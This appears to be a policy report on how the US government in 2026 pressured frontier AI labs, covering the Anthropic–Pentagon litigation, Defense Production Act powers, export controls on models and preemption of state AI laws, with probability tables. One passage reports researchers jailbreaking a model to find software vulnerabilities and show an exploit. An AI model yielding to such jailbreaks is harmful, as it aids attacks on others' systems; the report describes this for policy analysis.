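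On August 27 Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 did not apply. The Pentagon had first said that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it offered no evidence that the company could. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, again without evidence that the company planned to. Lin also found that Hegseth had no power to order defense contractors to boycott Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

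The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which included Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

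The rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ, and a company can be "any person" without being an enemy of the United States. They are hard to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found illegal retaliation while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the contract terms Anthropic rejected, not to its speech. The free-speech claim depends on which of the two led to the designation.

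On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

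At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its private business with defense contractors.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act gives the president several powers that differ greatly in how much they take from a company.

| Power | What the president can do | Possible use on an AI lab |
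|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Put a government order ahead of other customers' orders | Guaranteed access to a model the lab already sells |
| Compelled contracts | Make a capable company accept and carry out a contract | Service to the Pentagon after the lab has refused |
| Allocations | Control the distribution of materials, services and facilities | Chips or data-center time for a government project |
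| Financing | Offer loans, guarantees and promises to buy | Money for secure data centers |

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that defense officials routinely use the priorities power, including for software. The government used the allocations power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. Refusing an order under any of the first three powers can be a crime. The financing power, by contrast, requires a willing company. During the Korean War, the government used it to expand aluminum and titanium production by promising to buy the output. A lab short of money might find such an offer hard to decline, whatever the conditions.

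President Biden's 2023 reporting rule used a separate power to gather information, so it is a weak precedent for forcing a lab to supply anything. When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, and any order after that would need another extension.

### Can the Act reach a model?

Rozenshtein distinguishes two things the Pentagon might have demanded. One was the same Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic would argue that it had never sold Claude that way. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both protections. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers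 necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording slightly favors the government, though neither side would be sure to win.

Lin's findings came six months after that analysis and probably help the government on this point. If Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and the software would be identical without them, it is harder to argue that Claude without those limits is a different product.

The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that the Act should say so clearly if Congress meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily sell. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague laws. The government's best reply is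 that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help investigators unlock an iPhone. That case is only a partial guide, because the government relied on an old procedural law that gave it no clear power to compel production. No court has settled whether a lab expresses its own views when it trains a model to refuse some requests, so forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question.

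Legal compulsion also poses a practical problem. An order binds the company, but its researchers could resign, and those who stayed might do poor work without anyone being able to prove it.

Neither demand would have let officials stop a training run. They would need the allocations power to do that, by directing chips away from the run. A president who used that power against a lab's training and also compelled the lab to provide a model without limits could meet both halves of the control test for nationalization, if the courts allowed it.

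### Steel mills and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. Congress had rejected a proposal for a similar power in 1947. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

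A president who seized an AI lab without a law authorizing it would be in much the same position as Truman. An order under the Defense Production Act would have a stronger legal basis, because Congress passed the Act. But the original 1950 version let the president requisition property, and Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A lab could therefore argue that the present Act covers contracts and supplies but not the seizure of its weights.

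*Youngstown* gives a lab less protection against losing the government's business. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that argument but found the same order illegal on free-speech and other grounds.

The constitutional duty to pay compensation makes a taking more expensive but doesn't forbid it, and the owner usually has to sue for the money afterward. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. If the government copied a lab's weights and the lab could go on selling access to its own copy, the compensation might therefore be modest, even if the model were very valuable to the military.

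Wartime cases suggest that the government may owe little when it takes over a business or its output. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to end a strike, and company managers kept running them under federal direction. In 1951 the Supreme Court treated this as a taking and upheld an award of $2,241.26 to one small mining company for losses caused by a federal wage decision. In a 1923 case, the Court denied compensation to a company that had lost a favorable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. An AI lab's customers would probably have the same difficulty getting compensated if a military order took the computing power that served them.

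### Two readings of the dispute

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, call the threat to use the Defense Production Act probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history. Someone who agrees could argue that the government is ready to command:

1. The defense secretary threatened, with a deadline, to compel a lab to provide its model on terms it had rejected.
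2. When the lab refused, officials used powers that no ordinary customer has. Hegseth tried to cut it off from every company that works with the military, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phaseout.
3. They did this over two prohibited uses, at a time when they had other suppliers.
4. They would therefore go further to control a model that they couldn't replace.

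The first three premises are well supported. Lin found that the government had acted as a sovereign and not merely as a party to a contract. The inference to the fourth is much weaker, because the government had other suppliers and could punish Anthropic with little loss. Officials were more accommodating when they wanted something only Anthropic had. In April, after the company announced Mythos, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The government was still willing to use its legal powers, and in June it restricted the company's models through export controls, but those controls did not give it a model to run.

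The opposing case is that this was an arm's-length relationship under strain:

1. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, kept its two prohibitions and went on training models.
2. The Pentagon took its business to competitors.
3. Anthropic sued, and the government obeyed Lin's first order for five months while it contested the case.
4. A buyer and a supplier that can leave each other, and that settle their quarrels in court, are at arm's length.

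The second premise leaves out too much here. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", yet officials turned to them anyway. The fourth premise also gives lawsuits too much weight. The steel companies sued Truman while his officials held their mills, so a company can sue a government that has already taken it over. Who wins and whether the government obeys the ruling matter more than whether a company sues.

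The arm's-length reading better describes who held the decision rights afterward. Anthropic still decided what to train and what to sell, and the Pentagon ended up with less access to Claude than before. But the other reading better describes what officials were prepared to try. The dispute is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting arm's-length relationship than for nationalization. The government singled out one lab for a boycott, which it would not have done if it were content with general rules, but it would probably have tried harder to keep Claude if it were determined to control it.

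### What would separate the readings

An exclusive award, a compulsory order or a court ruling upholding such an order would be stronger evidence of which outcome is coming than another round of threats, though much would depend on the details. The likelihoods are rough guesses, and the last column starts from probabilities of 30% for nationalization and 35% each for partnership and arm's-length regulation.

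| Event | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order puts the Pentagon first in line for a model already on sale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 32%, 38%, 30% |
| An order makes a lab supply its best model without limits on use | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 58%, 34%, 8% |
| The same order, and a court upholds it | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 64%, 31%, 5% |
| A lab agrees to sell its best model only to the government | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 70%, 27%, 3% |

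The exclusive award moves the estimate most because a lab with only one customer has trouble refusing that customer's demands. The government would not need to compel such a lab, and participants in the 2025 workshop thought a willing contractor three times as likely as a company compelled by law. An award to a single lab that kept its commercial customers would be much weaker evidence, since the Pentagon often buys a weapon or service from one company.

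A court ruling would add less evidence than the order itself, because issuing the order would already show what officials were willing to do. But a ruling for the government would make the next order easier to issue and harder to resist. Baker notes that having a power can be enough for officials to get a result through consultation, without invoking it. After such a ruling, labs might give way in private, and outsiders would then see fewer orders even as government control increased.

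## Export licensing and government say over model release

Export law gave the US government its first working veto over the release of a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to force two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, without a new act of Congress or an order under the Defense Production Act. The veto meets neither half of the control test for nationalization, because it does not give officials a model to run or stop the lab from training the next one. But it takes away the lab's right to decide when to release a model and to whom, and that right is one of the main differences between partnership and arm's-length regulation.

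### How export law reaches a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Officials wrote most of these rules for things that cross a border, such as machines and blueprints, but a frontier model usually stays on American servers while customers worldwide use it remotely.

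Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest case for export control because a lab that copies its weights to a data center in Japan has sent the technology itself abroad.

A lab can also export its weights without sending them abroad. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If weights are on the control list, a lab may therefore need a license before it gives a French researcher on a work visa access to them in San Francisco.

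Most customers use a model remotely and never receive its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

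Officials might instead try to control a model's answers. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But export rules assume that a known sender passes fixed information to a known recipient, as Just Security has pointed out, while a model produces new answers on demand for users who may be anonymous.

### The 2025 rule on weights

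In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule created category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used for mandatory reporting in 2023. A lab would have needed a license to send such weights to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, which nobody can contain after publication, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

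The controls on models were close to pure arm's-length regulation. The threshold was public and applied to every lab, and labs could still release models at home and sell access abroad without asking for permission.

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. Accounts of the rule's legal status differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as repealed, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced. The difference could matter in a crisis, because officials can start enforcing a dormant rule faster than they can write a new one.

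### From the June 2 order to the June 30 withdrawal

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Labs could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials.

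The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. A lab that used the full 30 days would therefore wait longer than that before selling the model to everyone.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that labs can stay out of the framework but cannot avoid the NSA's benchmarking. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are secret.

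Trump also wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This means the new framework creates no power to require one, but it is not a promise that the government won't. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected organizations doing defensive security work in a program called Project Glasswing.

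At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export license for named items, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. He also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

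Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US government's directive and no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had gotten Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities,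 and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, but it does not settle whether the company responded properly when officials first raised the problem.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, stayed under the original restrictions, so for a few days only Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use. This makes more sense if officials were mainly concerned with who would use the model.

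Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

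Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work beside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

### Customer by customer at OpenAI

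In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI limited the release without receiving a letter, starting a preview with about 20 companies on June 26.

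OpenAI's public and internal accounts differ on how much the government decided. Publicly, OpenAI said it had "shared" the participants with the government, and Fortune (2026) reports that it called its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). His message to staff is probably the better evidence, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound independent in public. The company also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (Cybersecurity Dive).

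CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

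That denial is formally accurate, since officials had no published power to approve GPT-5.6 and OpenAI could have refused their request. But it describes the choice OpenAI faced much less convincingly, because two weeks earlier the same administration had shut down a competitor's newest models with a single letter.

### Releases after June

Reports in July suggested that officials were still choosing early users. CNBC's sources said that the government was using a program called Gold Eagle to decide which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs had previously made those choices themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak. The White House again described participation as voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but their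 account is consistent with Altman's message and Lutnick's list.

The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). More than a dozen companies went to the White House the next day to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says the framework covers only closed models and has no single agency or official in charge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that it amounted to "soft compliance", because a company could not really refuse once the White House decided its model was a security risk. The framework was still unpublished around September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains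 hidden*.

OpenAI seems to have had more control over the release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on September 3. It had slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Organizations in Daybreak got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, apparently without a public order or request to hold it back.

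These releases are modest evidence that the emergency had passed, and would be stronger evidence if the framework were public. If officials now settle their concerns with a lab during the 30-day window, outsiders will see only a phased launch that looks like the lab's own decision. The July reports also suggest that the government may have approved the organizations in Daybreak that received GPT-6 Astra first.

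### Was the June 12 letter legal?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government had a plausible legal framework, unlike in its earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One difficulty with the published text is that controlled "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also never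 used a provision about specific countries' spies to require a license for all foreigners worldwide.

The hardest question is whether answering someone's request "releases" the model to them. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and Fable 5's users never saw its weights or code. Commerce could reply that access lets competitors copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this.

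The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be a far more practical way to copy what is valuable. Even so, distillation would justify limiting customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but not banning a Canadian lawyer who sends ten a day.

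Export law most strongly supports the order's restrictions on Anthropic's foreign researchers, who may handle the weights themselves. On June 26, Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on most outside customers, the part of the order that export law supports least.

The process also involved unusually little review. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice procedure that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the State, Defense and Energy Departments review export license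 applications but do not have to sign off on such letters (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler is probably right about ordinary "is informed" letters, which usually concern a few risky buyers. His answer is weaker for a letter that also relied on the emerging-technology provision and took a mass-market product away from everyone. An interagency review might have drawn attention to the NSA's use of Mythos for its own work, and might have tested the evidence. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

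No court had ruled on these questions when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon but chose to negotiate over the controls. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 because its Canadian staff had lost access, but the withdrawal a week later removed the immediate need for a ruling. Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 act from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a lab would have to argue that officials had exceeded their authority under the act or violated the Constitution.

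### Four ways to control a release

A government can influence model releases through a published rule, a letter to one company, an informal request or a standing veto. These methods differ greatly as signposts. The likelihoods below are rough guesses, and the last column again uses starting probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%.

| Event | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length | Resulting probabilities |
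|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published rule requires every lab to get a license to export weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 32%, 30%, 38% |
| A letter blocks one lab's model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 44%, 41%, 15% |
| Officials ask a lab to limit a release, and it agrees | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 34%, 46%, 20% |
| Officials gain a lasting power to block any frontier release, without published criteria | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 55%, 39%, 6% |

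A published export rule for AI models would barely change the estimate of whether labs will be nationalized, brought into partnership or regulated at arm's length. Governments that regulate nuclear equipment and chips at arm's length also control their export, and a government that had taken over the labs would also want to keep model weights in the country. BIS could still write such a rule. Mayer Brown suggests it could define the models of concern by their technical features and list them in a holding category for newly controlled items, so that every lab would know whether its models were covered.

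A letter to one company is strong evidence against arm's-length regulation because the company cannot know the standard beforehand and its competitors may never face it. Anthropic's tests suggested that other models on sale had the abilities that worried officials, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. A letter is much weaker evidence of whether partnership or nationalization is more likely, because officials might be willing to stop a release in either case.

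A lab's agreement to an informal request is stronger evidence of partnership than of nationalization or arm's-length regulation, because in a partnership the government and the lab decide on releases together, case by case. Some of these requests would also occur under arm's-length regulation, since companies often delay a product when a regulator raises a safety concern. The request to OpenAI would fit arm's-length regulation better if officials had asked only for time to run tests and had not also approved the customers.

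A standing veto could fit any of the three end states, depending on its terms. Drug regulators exercise theirs under a statute, with published standards and a right of appeal. Anthropic has asked for something similar. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. If officials can use a veto at their own discretion, they could ask for early access, compute or eventually a copy of the weights in exchange for permission to release. The last row therefore points more toward nationalization than the other rows do, although a veto alone would leave training with the lab.

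The June letter and the request to OpenAI should not count as independent events, because the same administration issued them two weeks apart, and both followed from its alarm about models that can find and exploit software flaws.

### How much can 18 days show?

One argument against the importance of the June order is that it ended quickly. Officials received a worrying report, used the most readily available legal tool, met opposition from both parties and much of the security industry, and lifted the restriction after 18 days. No licensing system followed, and by September OpenAI was releasing a more capable model on what looked like its own schedule.

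Others reply that the order set a precedent. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Anthropic's commitments apply to models it has not yet built. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS can still restrict who gets a model if its developer bypasses the voluntary process, and that companies now know this. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a lab not to take part.

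The next order would also be easier to carry out. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can block foreigners without cutting off Americans, officials will face fewer complaints at home when they use the power again.

The precedent also has drawbacks for the government. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI, and every customer who moves to a foreign or open-weight model reduces what an American export license can control. The Anthropic letter may not have been decisive in OpenAI's cooperation, since OpenAI said it had its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what GPT-5.6 could do in combination with other tools.

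The argument that the restriction set a precedent is still the stronger one, because a restriction doesn't have to last to set a precedent. A veto can shape releases for years without being used, as long as labs believe that officials would use it. The quick withdrawal is better evidence of how far officials wanted to go. Suppose that, after such a letter, the chance that officials withdraw it within weeks in return for commitments is 60% on the way to nationalization, 90% on the way to partnership and 80% on the way to arm's-length regulation. The withdrawal would then move the probabilities from 44% for nationalization, 41% for partnership and 15% for arm's-length regulation to about 35%, 49% and 16%. This would reverse most of the increase that the letter caused for nationalization, but almost none of the decrease for arm's-length regulation.

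The best test of the precedent would be a lab releasing a highly capable closed model without offering the government early access. If Commerce did nothing, the June order would look like a one-time reaction to a frightening report. A second letter from Commerce would show that the voluntary framework is backed by a license requirement, whatever the White House calls it.

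## Federal preemption of state AI laws

In early December 2026 the only US laws written specifically to regulate frontier labs were those of California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department had used its June veto on a single company. Congress could override the state laws through preemption. Both people who want the government to leave labs alone and people who want a strong federal regulator have asked for this, so preemption by itself is weak evidence about who will end up controlling the labs.

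### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict. Preemption is express when Congress passes a statute barring states from regulating a subject. Conflict preemption applies even without such a provision, when a company cannot obey both laws or when a state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. A lab would face a direct conflict if New York required it to publish test results that federal officials had classified.

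Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it let California block new plants because the state's reasons were economic. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, a lab challenging a state law would have trouble arguing either field or conflict preemption.

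A president can't fill that gap by executive order alone. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, so an order displaces state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts could ignore a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling them to apply an international court's ruling. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave them.

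Presidents have more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with agreements the executive branch had made with Germany and other countries. A president who signed an AI agreement with China might use that precedent against a state law that conflicted with it.

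### The three state laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

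All three are examples of arm's-length regulation. They apply to every developer above a size threshold, and the labs still decide what to train and when to release it. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

State AI laws are only modest evidence of whether the country is heading toward nationalization, partnership or arm's-length regulation. States have no army that needs frontier models and no power over exports, so they would probably pass such laws whatever the federal government planned. Similar rules in a federal statute would be stronger evidence, because the federal government could instead nationalize labs or partner with them.

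### Why preemption is an ambiguous sign

If Congress displaces the state laws and adds no rules of its own, it is natural to conclude that labs will be freer. That conclusion has three premises:

1. The state laws are the only general rules aimed at frontier labs.
2. Congress removes them and puts nothing in their place.
3. Federal officials do not fill the gap by other means.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Officials would still have export controls, contracts and the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. With no public rules to apply, they might settle each release privately with the lab, which would be a partnership. If officials let the lab decide whether to release the next model that alarms them, preemption has freed the industry. If they instead send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, preemption has removed only the part of regulation that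 the public could see.

Preemption points to arm's-length regulation when Congress gives the states' job to a federal agency, provided that the agency applies the same published standards to every lab, labs can challenge its decisions in court, and it does not get models for its own use. A regulator with vague criteria could bargain with each lab over release, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. The details to check are therefore the criteria for blocking a model, the route for appeal, and what happens to any copy of the weights that the agency uses for testing.

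Preemption on national security grounds could lead to closer control:

1. Washington declares frontier AI a security matter that states must leave alone.
2. Labs no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents under state law.
3. Officials and labs can then make arrangements that fewer outsiders know about or can challenge.
4. Officials use that freedom to take more decisions away from the labs.

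The first three steps could happen without the fourth. Congress kept states out of nuclear safety and still let private companies own reactors. A government that wanted to take over frontier training would also have little need to preempt state law first, because states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. A federal power to start and stop training runs, or a requirement that labs hand over a usable copy of each model, would be much better evidence of nationalization than preemption. Senator Blackburn's March draft combined preemption with a study of nationalization, but a study would create neither that power nor that requirement.

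Rough likelihoods show how much the accompanying facts matter. The last column again uses starting probabilities of 30% for nationalization and 35% each for partnership and arm's-length regulation.

| Event | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress preempts state frontier laws, details unknown | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 31%, 31%, 38% |
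| It adds no federal rules | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 28%, 39%, 33% |
| It creates a regulator with published standards and court review | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 19%, 29%, 52% |
| It cites national security and lets officials halt training without published criteria | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 71%, 25%, 4% |

For simplicity, the table treats the last three events as the only ways preemption could happen, so their likelihoods add up to those in the first row. Learning only that preemption had happened would hardly change the estimate, although one of the three events would be among the strongest signs of nationalization.

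### From a moratorium to a federal standard

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state laws without offering federal rules in exchange. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule required its provisions to concern the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. This was no longer strictly preemption, since a state could turn down the money and keep its laws.

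A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote showed how unpopular it was to cancel state protections without replacing them. It is weaker evidence of attitudes toward frontier labs, because many opponents were mainly worried about children's safety online or musicians' control over their own voices.

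Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Federal communications and trade regulators were to look for ways to preempt state rules, and White House advisers were to draft a national law. The order could not override state laws by itself. Judges would have to agree with the lawsuits, regulators could use only the authority Congress had already given them, and Congress would have to pass the draft law.

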